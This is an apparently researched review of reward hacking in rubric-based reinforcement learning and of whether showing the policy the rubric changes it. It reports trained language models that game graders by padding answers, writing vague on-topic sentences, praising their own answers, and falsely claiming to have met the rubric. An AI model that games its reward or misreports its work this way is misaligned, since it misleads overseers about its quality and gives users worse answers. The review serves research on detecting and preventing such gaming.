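# Does Showing a Model the Grading Rubric Increase Reward Gaming?

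## What a rubric reward is, and how a policy can come to see the rubric

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on open-ended tasks, such as giving medical advice or explaining a piece of science, for which no program can check whether an answer is right. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an answer, a scoring procedure assigns it a number, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring answers more likely. This works well in mathematics and coding, where a known solution or a set of test cases supplies the number. For open-ended tasks, developers instead write a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria, and a second language model marks each answer against it. Developers first used rubrics to test finished models, as with HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written criteria that OpenAI released in May 2025. Gunjal, Wang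 and colleagues (2025) then used such rubrics as the reward in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and many groups have followed.

Developers must decide whether to show the rubric to the model during training. Usually they don't, and the model writes from the prompt alone and receives a score. But developers have also put the rubric in the model's prompt, shown it for a while and then removed it, and given it only to a second copy of the model that acts as a teacher. Seeing the criteria might help the model learn what a good answer contains. It might also help the model get higher scores without writing better answers, which researchers call reward hacking or reward gaming.

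### How an answer becomes a reward

The policy, the language model being trained, writes the answers. The grader, a second model that papers also call the judge or the verifier, reads each answer alongside the rubric and decides which criteria the answer meets. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the grader was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt.

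Suppose criterion k carries weight wₖ, and sₖ is 1 when the grader finds that the answer meets it and 0 when it does not. The reward is then

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

or the share of the available weight that the answer has earned. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, use exactly this formula, and most of the field uses it or something close. Dividing by the total weight makes a question with seven criteria comparable with one that has thirty.

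Papers differ over how to treat faults. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, give an example rubric for a request to introduce reinforcement learning. It awards 3 points for a step-by-step structure and 6 for explaining agent, environment and reward, and deducts 7 for confusing the roles of environment and reward. They divide the total by the positive points only, so a bad answer can score below zero. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give credit for each fault that an answer avoids, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole list and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. That version did best overall in their tests, but it hides how the criteria add up.

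The rewards then drive the update. Most of this work uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares the answers to one prompt with each other. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. The update makes an answer with a positive advantage more probable and an answer with a negative advantage less probable, and a clipping rule limits how far one update can move the policy. Older methods train another copy of the model to predict the score that an answer should get. GRPO uses the group's average instead and saves the memory, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

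The policy learns only from differences in reward within the group, so if all 16 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on training. For this reason, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (*ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, 2026) tune the difficulty of their tasks so that models sometimes succeed. They add that a long rubric reduces the problem, since an answer that meets 28 of 30 criteria earns more than one that meets 15. Still, GRPO cannot reinforce a behavior that none of the 16 answers shows.

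The policy also receives just one number for a whole answer. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, point out that this number carries little information about which decisions earned or lost points. A policy that cannot see the rubric has to learn what earns points by trial and error over many prompts.

### A worked example

Take an invented case. A parent writes that a four-year-old who weighs 16 kg has a fever of 38.6 °C and takes no other medicine. How much paracetamol (acetaminophen) can the parent give, and when should they call a doctor? The policy produces three answers:

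- Answer A is short and correct, and covers everything on the rubric.
- Answer B runs to three pages. It covers everything on the rubric under a row of headings, lists eleven illnesses that can cause a fever, and recommends a cold bath to bring the temperature down, which pediatricians advise against.
- Answer C is as sound as A but leaves out the warning about cold remedies. That is reasonable, since the parent has said that the child takes nothing else.

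| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States a single dose of about 240 mg | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives at least four hours between doses and at most four doses in 24 hours | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names warning signs that call for urgent care | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Warns that some cold remedies also contain paracetamol | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Is clear and well organized | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
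| Reward | 20 | 20/20 = 1.00 | 20/20 = 1.00 | 17/20 = 0.85 |

The padded answer, B, ties with the best answer, A, and beats C, even though most parents would prefer C to B. The group's mean is 0.95 and its standard deviation is about 0.07, so the advantages are roughly +0.7 for A, +0.7 for B and −1.4 for C. GRPO therefore pushes the policy toward the three-page answer exactly as hard as toward the short one. If A had omitted any listed item, B alone would have had the highest score.

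The grader applied the rubric correctly. No criterion covers the cold bath or the length, so B loses no points for either. Real rubrics are similar. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by what each one checks, and found that 90.2% of the weight rewards an answer for containing something. Only 8.6% goes to checking that claims are true or that unwanted material is absent. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways an answer might go wrong.

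Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, show how serious an unlisted error can be. They took answers to medical questions, planted one clinical error in each, and graded both versions on the same rubric. In one case, a hundredfold dosing error left the score practically unchanged. To check that the planted errors mattered, they had twelve clinical reviewers read 117 pairs. In 80.3% of the reviews, the clinician judged the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

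### General standards and mark schemes

The first and last criteria in the table differ in kind. "Is clear and well organized" is a general standard that would suit almost any question, while "States a single dose of about 240 mg" suits only this question and contains the answer. A rubric written for one question, with criteria that contain the answer, is a mark scheme.

In one training run, Gunjal and colleagues gave every prompt the same four criteria, one of which was that the response be concise and avoid repetition. They also used rubrics specific to each question. One question concerns a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (a dangerous excess of acid in the blood) and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose), but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the acidity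 too fast can do harm. A criterion with the top weight of 5 requires the answer to recommend "about 150 mEq" over those four hours.

A policy that reads the criterion about bicarbonate can copy the dose, whereas one that reads the criterion about conciseness learns a rule but still has to work out the dose. The policy can also copy the justification for the dose, because another criterion in the rubric explains why doctors make only a partial correction at first.

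The two kinds are the ends of a scale. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe general principles as a starting distribution over possible criteria, and the rubric for a single question as the same thing after one has seen the question. Rubrics for a whole field, such as medicine, lie between. The rubrics in actual use lean toward the mark scheme:

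- RubricHub, the public training set that Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, describe, pairs about 110,000 questions with machine-written rubrics. The models that write the criteria have a reference answer in front of them, and a medical question gets more than 30 criteria on average. When Farrow and colleagues made rubrics by this method for their own test, 79% of the criteria concerned specific facts.
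- *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 2,500 cases and 30 criteria for each, mixes common and case-specific items. About 42% of its criteria are unique to a single case, and many of the case-specific ones name drugs, doses or laboratory thresholds.

A grader that has the correct dose in front of it only needs to compare the response with it, so Mehta and colleagues advise rubric writers to put answer keys directly into factual criteria. The grader then "verifies instead of recalling." Farrow and colleagues tested fact-heavy rubrics on hard pairs of a correct and a false answer. The rubrics scored 0.792 at ranking the correct answer higher, where 0.5 is chance. Without the fact-checking criteria, the score fell to 0.662 and the share of tied pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%. In training, too, Gunjal and colleagues got weaker results from four generic criteria than from question-specific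 ones.

The criteria that make a rubric worth training on are largely the ones that reveal the answer. A developer could show the policy only the general standards and withhold the facts, but Yang and colleagues regard general items as the easiest to exploit, since one trick works on every prompt. For example, a policy can satisfy "well-organized" by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the content.

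### Who reads the rubric, and when

Rubrics reach policies by several routes, and some policies never see one at all.

- With a hidden rubric, only the grader reads the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues trained this way: the policy's context held the user's message and nothing else.
- With a rubric shown throughout training, the criteria stand in the policy's prompt whenever it writes an answer for grading.
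- With a rubric shown and then withdrawn, the policy has criteria in its prompt early in training and loses them later. Zhou and colleagues call this scaffolding, a term from educational psychology for help that a teacher gradually takes away.
- With a teacher copy, a frozen duplicate of the model reads the rubric and the policy does not. The policy learns to match the duplicate's word-by-word predictions. Rezaei and colleagues train in this way with no grader in the loop.
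- With a published rubric, anyone can read the criteria and train on them, as with RubricHub and HealthBench.
- With a rubric visible in use, the finished model reads the criteria as part of a task, for instance because a user has pasted in the marking sheet for an assignment.

The teacher copy and scaffolding are both cases of training on privileged information, which is available during training but not when the model is used. Publishing the rubric differs from the other routes because it changes who can optimize for the criteria without necessarily changing the prompt. A developer can train on a public rubric while the policy sees only questions and scores.

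### Telling gaming from learning

Reward gaming means raising the rubric score without the improvement in quality that the rubric is meant to measure. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this by treating the grader's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, a bias term for whatever the grader rewards apart from quality, and random noise. Reward hacking occurs when the average bias term grows over training while average true quality stalls or falls. This strict definition excludes a policy that pads its answers while also improving them slightly, even though part of the increase in its score would come from the padding.

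Training shows only the total score. If it rises by ten points, the answers may have improved, the grader may be crediting criteria that they don't meet, or the policy may have learned to pack in listed items, as answer B does. If the policy is shown the rubric, the score may also rise just because the policy can read the criteria. Rezaei and colleagues gave untrained models the rubric along with the question, and scores rose by 31 to 46 points. Qwen-2.5-7B went from 33 to 78 on medical questions. Some of those answers were presumably better, since the right dose serves a patient better than the wrong one, but the model had learned nothing that it could carry over to the next question. Comparing a policy that has the rubric in its prompt with one that doesn't therefore mostly measures the effect of reading the rubric, so a fair test of training methods has to remove it from both prompts.

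Researchers have three main ways of checking whether a rubric score is deserved. One is to grade the same answers twice on the same rubric, with the training grader and with a stronger independent grader from another model family. Yang and colleagues did this every 20 training steps, with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as the check. They looked for the two graders' scores to diverge during training, since a constant difference in strictness cannot make one score fall while the other rises. They did not interpret the size of the gap, which could simply mean that one grader is stricter. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three models and measured the weighted fraction of the policy's newly credited criteria that all three rejected.

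This method catches errors by the grader, but it cannot catch answer B because an independent grader using the same rubric would also pass the cold bath.

Another way is to score answers on criteria that were not used in the reward. A developer can hold out some criteria for each question or use a separate benchmark. Yang and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues both trained on RubricHub and tested on HealthBench. A policy that has learned to write better answers should also improve on criteria it was not trained on. However, padding can satisfy some of those criteria too. Mahmoud and colleagues found that HealthBench gives 76.1% of its weight to the presence of content, so longer answers have an advantage there as well.

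The third way uses no rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had three models compare answers from the trained and untrained policy, rating each from 1 to 7 on completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety, and then overall. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the scores. This is the measure most likely to penalize answer B, and in their medical run it favored the untrained policy even though the training grader was accurate. But judges without a rubric have their own biases. Wang and colleagues gave a grader known biases, such as favoring answers that praise themselves, and used it to train policies. The policies that exploited these biases did worse on tests of the skill they were training for. Some of them lost almost nothing on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a model compares whole answers, and the researchers suspect that its judge had the same biases.

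All three methods usually rely on models for the checking. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical and science experts on several thousand individual verdicts. The panel's members scored about 80 out of 100 on macro-F1, a standard measure of agreement, and GPT-4o-mini scored about 75. That agreement is high enough to detect a large divergence but probably too low to detect a difference of a point or two between training methods.

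### What sight of the rubric could change

Showing a policy the rubric can affect it through information and through targeting. Information can help because GRPO reinforces only what the policy writes. A policy that never mentions a daily maximum for paracetamol never earns the points for doing so, and training cannot reinforce the behavior. Zhou and colleagues call this an exploration bottleneck, and put criteria in the prompt to get past it. With the criterion in the prompt, the policy writes the sentence, the grader credits it, and the update can reinforce it.

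Targeting uses the same knowledge. A policy that knows the list can spend its effort on the five listed items and neglect the rest, while one that doesn't has some reason to attend to everything a reader might want. Text written to earn credit for listed criteria, whether or not it improves the answer, is called criterion-targeted output. The incentive to produce it is stronger with a mark scheme, because stating the listed fact takes less work than reasoning toward it.

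The two effects should produce different results. If the information effect dominates, the independent grader's score, performance on criteria not used in training, and results in the comparison without a rubric should all improve along with the training score, and the gain should persist when the rubric is removed from the prompt. If the targeting effect dominates, improvement should be largely limited to the listed criteria, while answers grow longer and unlisted qualities stall or decline.

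A policy can learn to target a hidden rubric, because training over thousands of prompts reinforces the habits that score well, and policies do game rubrics they have never read. The question is how much showing the rubric increases or reduces this gaming. No published experiment appears to have changed only whether the policy sees the rubric and then measured gaming with an independent grader, so most of the evidence on this question is indirect.

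## Gaming when the policy never sees the rubric

Most documented reward gaming occurred with hidden rubrics, so any claim about the effect of showing the rubric has to use the amount of gaming under a hidden rubric as its baseline.

### How scores leak a hidden rubric

A policy that receives only scores can still learn a lot about the criteria behind them. Suppose nine of the policy's 16 answers to the earlier question about the feverish child list warning signs that call for urgent care. The rubric has a criterion for this, so those nine score higher on average than the other seven. GRPO then makes everything in them slightly more likely, including the warning signs and any tone or layout they happened to share. The scores from one prompt aren't enough to separate the effect of the warning signs from that of the shared tone or layout.

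Training on thousands of prompts can teach a policy what rubrics tend to reward, even if it never sees one. Many medical rubrics have a criterion about warning signs, so training repeatedly pushes the policy toward listing them. A layout that happened to accompany the list on one prompt earns nothing on the next, so its effect averages out. A detail that earns points on only one prompt, such as a 240 mg dose, isn't reinforced again unless training returns to that prompt. The policy ends up learning something like an average of all the rubrics used to score it: say when to see a doctor, use headings, mention side effects, and add a caveat.

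The scores also reveal the grader's tendencies. If the grader accepts "seek help if symptoms get worse" as a list of warning signs, training reinforces that vague sentence because it scores as well as a real list, uses fewer words and suits every illness.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains why cheap text has the advantage. Let pₖ be the probability that an answer meets criterion k. The expected reward is then

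E[R] = Σ wₖpₖ / Σ wₖ

so each unit of increase in pₖ adds wₖ / Σ wₖ, however hard it was to achieve. A correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care can carry the same weight as a reminder to drink fluids. The model can already write the reminder, so it turns up in the samples and GRPO can reinforce it at once. The decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks. This is an argument about the objective and doesn't prove that an optimizer will behave this way, but it needs no assumption that the policy has read anything.

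Wang and colleagues gave graders known biases and measured how soon a policy began to exploit them. Their training grader added a bonus of 0.5 to the rubric score whenever an answer had one particular feature. They did not tell the policy, Qwen3-4B, about the bonus. They tried four features on two sets of tasks, and the policy began to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The table gives the training step at which this started. The last column shows how often the untrained model produced the feature when prompted to.

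| Feature that earned the bonus | Onset, instruction-following tasks | Onset, health conversations | Produced on request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Particular words | step 116 | step 91 | 100% |
| Blessing phrases | never | step 68 | 99% |
| Praise of the answer itself | step 478 | step 460 | 95% |
| A fixed layout | step 301 | never | 66% |

To explain the differences in timing, Wang and colleagues compared how often each feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. Within each set of tasks, the more strongly a feature was associated with good answers, the sooner the policy exploited it. Training toward better answers also makes such features more common. The policy took longest to exploit self-praise, which was at first more common in the weaker answers.

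The last column gives a rough idea of how much secrecy helps. A model that had read about the bonus could have collected it on most answers from the first step, whereas policies that had to discover it needed between 68 and 478 steps. In these runs, secrecy mostly delayed gaming. However, the bonus was easy to discover because it applied to every prompt, and all the runs used one small model. The policy that learned to praise itself on health questions ended at 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after the same training without the bonus and 42.8 for the untrained model.

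### Credit the grader should not have given

Graders make errors even when nobody plants them, and Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of a policy's apparent progress came from those errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on RubricHub's medical and science questions with two different training graders, and compared the graders' verdicts with those of a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that costs much more to run, agreed on 92% in both fields.

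The share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected was calculated every 25 steps. With the weak grader, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. So by the end of the weak medical run, about two thirds of the newly earned credit was for things that no panel member could find in the answer. The true shares are probably higher, because a credit didn't count as rejected if even one panel member accepted it.

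Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, wrote better answers but gamed the weak grader just as much. Their share of undeserved credit also rose by about 25 points. HealthBench scores, which did not involve the training grader or the panel, showed the same pattern. The medical policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader improved until about step 350 and then held steady.

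Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by the kind of mistake. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the grader gave credit for meeting only some of them. In 35%, the grader inferred a statement the answer never made, or overlooked a missing reason or qualifier. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the specific claim. These proportions barely changed during training or between graders, although the weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes.

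A policy can benefit from any of these mistakes without reading the criterion. A vague sentence on the right topic is enough, and the topic is usually easy to guess from the question.

Some policies go further and claim in their answers to have done the work. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on RubricHub's science questions without ever putting a rubric in its prompt. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers for statements such as "The response meets the rubric criteria." One answer got full marks for announcing a derivation that it didn't contain. When the same grader regraded the flagged answers under instructions to give no credit for such claims alone, the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. However, the rubric had reached this policy indirectly. Before reinforcement learning, it was trained to copy answers from a larger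 model that was given the rubric and instructed to maximize the score, and the researchers suspect that the claims started there. Another policy learned from the same larger model by matching its word probabilities instead of copying whole answers. It made such claims in only 1.7% of answers, and regrading hardly changed its score (0.894 to 0.889). In another run, the researchers asked the larger model for a complete answer and left out the instruction to maximize the score. The policy that copied those answers learned to write outlines instead, telling the reader to "provide a quantitative example" without providing one, and regrading cut its score from 0.677 to 0.362. Copying may have caused these habits, but the runs with planted biases show that scores alone can teach a policy to praise its own answers.

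### An accurate grader and an incomplete rubric

A better grader prevents most undeserved credit, but it can't penalize faults that the rubric doesn't mention. In the medical run with the strong grader, Mahmoud and colleagues' panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without a rubric. On the seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The average answer grew to 2.8 times its original length. Overall quality fell about twice as much with the weak grader.

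*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the same reversal on criteria written by physicians. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on RubricHub's medical prompts, then scored it on two kinds of HealthBench criteria, using a grader from a different model family than the one that supplied the reward. Averaged over three training runs, the score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria specific to each conversation, the kind used in training. It fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which are more general and test whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user. In a repeat of the experiment, most of the drop came in the first 50 steps, when the consensus score fell from 55.8 to 35.9.

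The problem is clearest with the shortest prompts. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for this case. The first requires a referral to emergency care that the parent won't miss in a long reply. The second requires the reply to ask for the missing facts that determine whether the baby needs emergency care, or to give advice for each likely situation. Covering every topic that a rubric on infant fever might list does not meet either criterion.

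The incentive to game the reward was measurable before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, and recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3. A paraphrase that kept the meaning changed the reward by about one point, so the last two edits went practically unpenalized.

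Shortening the answers did not raise the consensus score, although length had seemed the obvious cause because the trained answers were about four times as long as before. When the researchers halved the length limit, the answers became 42% shorter and the score stayed at 27.1. The researchers also sorted the same criteria, word for word, into a few groups and gave credit for a group only when the answer met every criterion in it. A policy could then no longer make up for a missed decision by mentioning a handful of easy items, and the consensus score rose to 34.9, still far below the untrained model's score.

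Gaming is worse in some fields than in others. In creative and professional writing, two judges who saw no rubric almost always preferred the trained policy. In science, one of them preferred the untrained model in 1% of the decided pairs and the other in 90%. The researchers can't fully explain why writing improved.

Another run came close to testing visibility itself. It used the same additive reward with Zhou and colleagues' scaffolding method, which puts criteria in the policy's prompt during part of training. That policy ended at 26.7 on the consensus criteria, compared with 26.0 for the policy that never saw a rubric, and both scored 32.1 on the conversation-specific ones. Their answers were almost equally long. The two methods batch their prompts differently, and scores varied by two or three points between repeated runs, so a modest effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed,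 though a large one probably could not have.

### Hiding criteria from the reward

Developers can also withhold criteria from the reward instead of the prompt. Yang and colleagues tried this after finding problems with ordinary training. When they trained Qwen3-8B the ordinary way on medical rubrics and tested it on a difficult subset of HealthBench, the independent grader's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the independent score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Late in that run, every answer hit the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

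Their remedy, rubric dropout, removes a new random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step. All the answers to a prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, since GRPO couldn't otherwise compare them. The table shows averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Independent score, medicine | Independent score, science | Training-rubric score, medicine | Training-rubric score, science |
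| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 | 98.0 | 94.8 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 | 97.8 | 96.3 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 | 97.6 | 95.7 |

Dropout hardly changed the peak scores. It slowed the later decline but did not stop it. With half the criteria dropped, the science policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak. At 60% dropout the benefit disappeared. Yang and colleagues had expected this, because the remaining criteria no longer cover everything that matters in an answer. The medical gain is small for an experiment with one run per setting. The science gain is more convincing, and dropout also helped smaller models in science.

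The mathematics shows why this is an unusual kind of hiding. Let δₖ be 1 or 0, depending on whether an answer meets criterion k, minus the group's average on that criterion. With the full rubric, the answer's lead over its group is u = Σ wₖδₖ. If each criterion drops out with probability f, the lead has

mean (1 − f)u and variance f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ²

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the factor 1 − f, so on average dropout steers the policy toward the same target as before. It only adds noise, and it adds the most to answers that depend on a single criterion. Suppose two answers each lead by 10 points and f is one half. If one criterion supplies the whole lead, the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points. If ten criteria supply one point each, the standard deviation is about 1.6 points. A trick that satisfies one heavy criterion therefore gets a less reliable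 reward than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

Dropout makes it unpredictable which criteria will count toward the reward at any given time, much as in the economic argument for unannounced tests. Each criterion still returns to the reward repeatedly, so none stays secret for long. The method would work just as well on a policy with the rubric in its prompt, though Yang and colleagues don't report trying that.

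Dropout also can't lower the score of an answer that meets every criterion. In the example of the feverish child, the padded answer with the cold bath gets full marks on any subset of the criteria. Dropout can only weaken the incentive to give that answer, by sometimes removing the criterion that the third answer fails.

Repeated criteria weaken the method further. If r criteria express the same requirement, dropping each one independently removes them all with probability fʳ, or only 12.5% for three near-copies at f = 0.5. Otherwise, at least one copy still rewards the same behavior. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped them together, which improved the independent score in both fields and at every model size. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the answers had the opposite effect and left the medical policy worse off than ordinary training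 did.

Another approach is to rewrite the hidden rubric as the policy changes. In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) have a model compare the policy's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer at each step. If the policy has met the wording of a criterion but not its intent, the model rewrites that criterion or adds a new one, and any answer that violates the new one scores zero. Of the methods they compared, only this one kept improving the policy relative to the reference answers throughout 300 steps.

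### What hiding still does

A policy that can't see the rubric for the feverish child question has to write an answer that suits every rubric the question might plausibly have. It has to know the facts specific to the question, such as the 240 mg figure, because it can't learn them from scores on other prompts.

Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that the leak passes on the general shape of a rubric but much less of its content. As their policies improved, the answers they wrote without the rubric came to resemble the ones they would write with it in the prompt. The untrained model, given the rubric, earned 75% of the available weight from the panel in medicine and 65% in science. Without the rubric, the policies trained with the weak grader never came near those figures. They stayed at least 45 points behind the scores they earned with the rubric in medicine, and at least 32 points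 behind in science.

Having to satisfy many possible lists can make a policy's answers worse for the reader. Suppose an extra item has probability q of being on the hidden list. Adding it raises the expected reward by qwₖ / Σ wₖ, and if no criterion penalizes length or irrelevance, adding it never lowers the reward. The policy then does best by including everything that might count. This may partly explain why policies trained on hidden rubrics write such long answers. A policy that could read the list would have no reason to add unlisted items, so showing the rubric might reduce this padding, although no experiment here tests that.

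Penalizing excess changes the incentive. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added one criterion to every hidden rubric, requiring the answer to address what the user asked, stay in scope and suit that user. The policy's score on the physicians' consensus criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.2, and its score on the conversation-specific criteria did not fall.

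## Putting the rubric in the prompt during training, and taking it away again

Putting criteria in the prompt can help a policy overcome the exploration bottleneck, but the finished model must answer without them. Several teams have therefore shown a policy the rubric during training and then tested it on the question alone. Their results conflict. One method that shows criteria and then withdraws them did better than hidden-rubric training in the paper that introduced it, but worse in two later reruns.

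### What reading the rubric does on its own

Rezaei and colleagues found that scores jumped in all four models they tested when the untrained models read the rubric. They call this jump the rubric-conditioning gap.

| Model | Medicine, question only | Medicine, with rubric | Science, question only | Science, with rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 27.0 | 71.0 | 31.0 | 62.0 |
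| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.0 | 78.0 | 38.0 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 43.6 | 89.8 | 47.1 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 48.4 | 91.6 | 51.5 | 83.6 |

In medicine, the smallest model scored 71.0 with the rubric, while the largest scored 48.4 without it. The gap is about 10 points smaller in science, perhaps because a model can see in the rubric that a derivation needs a certain step and still be unable to carry it out.

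Some of the gap comes from criteria that reveal part of the answer. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a policy at several stages of training on 4,000 further questions with known answers, using a program instead of a grader to check the results. Adding each question's criteria to the prompt after the words "Keep in mind the following criteria" raised accuracy at every stage, by about as much late in training as early. However, many of these criteria concern intermediate or final results, so the prompt probably gave away part of the solution.

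Reading a rule that contains no answers has a much smaller effect. *A Simple "Motivation" Can Enhance Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that an untrained model solved logic puzzles no better when the prompt explained how its answers would be scored, although the same explanation helped during training.

### How much help a group of answers needs

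Suppose a policy answering the question about the feverish child mentions in only 2% of its answers that some cold remedies also contain paracetamol. If p is the probability that one answer meets a criterion, and the answers are independent, the probability that at least one of G answers meets it is

1 − (1 − p)^G

For p = 0.02 and G = 8, at least one answer includes the warning in 15% of groups. In the other 85%, no answer earns the points, so the criterion has no effect on the update. If a reminder in the prompt raises p to 0.6, at least one of the eight answers almost always includes the warning.

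GRPO also needs an answer that misses the criterion, because it learns from differences within the group. The probability that the group contains both kinds is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

| Share of answers that meet the criterion | At least one of 8 meets it | The 8 answers differ on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 15% | 15% |
| 20% | 83% | 83% |
| 60% | 99.9% | 98% |
| 98% | nearly 100% | 15% |

The policy learns little from a criterion that almost all or almost none of its answers meet. Showing the whole rubric can lead almost every answer to meet many of the criteria. Before any training, Qwen3-8B-Thinking already earned 91.6% of the available weight in medicine with the rubric in its prompt.

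With a long rubric, some answer will usually still miss something, but the remaining differences in score are small and more likely to come from grading mistakes. GRPO scales small differences up to the size of large ones, so the policy could learn mostly from the grader's errors.

The other problem appears when the prompt no longer includes the rubric. If the update makes a good answer more likely given both the question and the rubric, the policy can raise its score just by getting better at following rubrics. It doesn't have to learn to include the warning about cold remedies when the prompt doesn't mention it.

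### Telling the policy how its answers are scored

Zhang and colleagues trained models with GRPO on puzzles in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out which characters are lying. A program gave 2 points for a correct answer, −1.5 for a wrong one and −2 for one it couldn't read, then added or subtracted a point for format. In ordinary training, each prompt contained only the puzzle and the required format. In their method, MeRF (motivation-enhanced reinforcement finetuning), each prompt also contained the scoring rule.

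Neither policy had the rule in its prompt at test time. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average accuracy was 0.51 after ordinary training and 0.63 after training with the rule. Training with the rule raised average accuracy for all six models in the study, by 0.03 to 0.15. On puzzles with eight characters, one more than in any training puzzle, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.39. On four sets of mathematics problems, a related model's average rose from 33.4% to 36.8%.

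Putting the rule back in the prompt at test time made little difference, so the policy hadn't come to depend on it, and the benefit must have come from training. Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit to exploration. The policy trained without the rule tended to settle on answers that earned only the format point and soon stopped varying them, while the policy trained with the rule kept trying for the larger reward. Halfway through training, at step 140, the policy trained with the rule was already more likely to solve a puzzle at least once in eight attempts than the ordinary policy was at step 280.

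They also tried giving the policy two flawed descriptions of the reward. One explained the points for correctness but left out those for format. It helped less than the full rule but more than no rule. The other reversed every score, so that the prompt appeared to reward wrong answers. Accuracy suffered at first and training was unstable, but the policy eventually outperformed both the ordinary policy and the one with the partial rule. The researchers suggest that it learned to ignore the stated scores, or recognized that they were backwards, and still benefited from the rest of the description. With enough training, a policy can learn to follow the actual reward even when the prompt contradicts it.

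The scoring rule is an extreme case of a general standard. It is the same for every puzzle, so the policy can learn it once, and it contains no information about who is lying. Answers within a group therefore still vary in correctness, even when the policy knows the rule well. The rule also leaves little to game, because a program compares each answer with the solution. A mark scheme differs on all of these points.

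### Showing part of the rubric, then none of it

Zhou and colleagues designed their scaffolding method, RuscaRL, for rubrics of this second kind. The eight answers in a group see different amounts of the rubric, and the amounts shrink as training proceeds. The share of criteria in the prompt for answer i is

[1 / (1 + e^(α(t − t₀)))] × (G − i) / (G − 1)

where t is the fraction of training completed and G is the number of answers. The second factor spreads the help across the group. With a rubric of 14 criteria, the first answer initially sees all 14, the next sees 12, and so on down to the eighth, which sees none. The method picks the criteria at random, and the grader always uses the full rubric.

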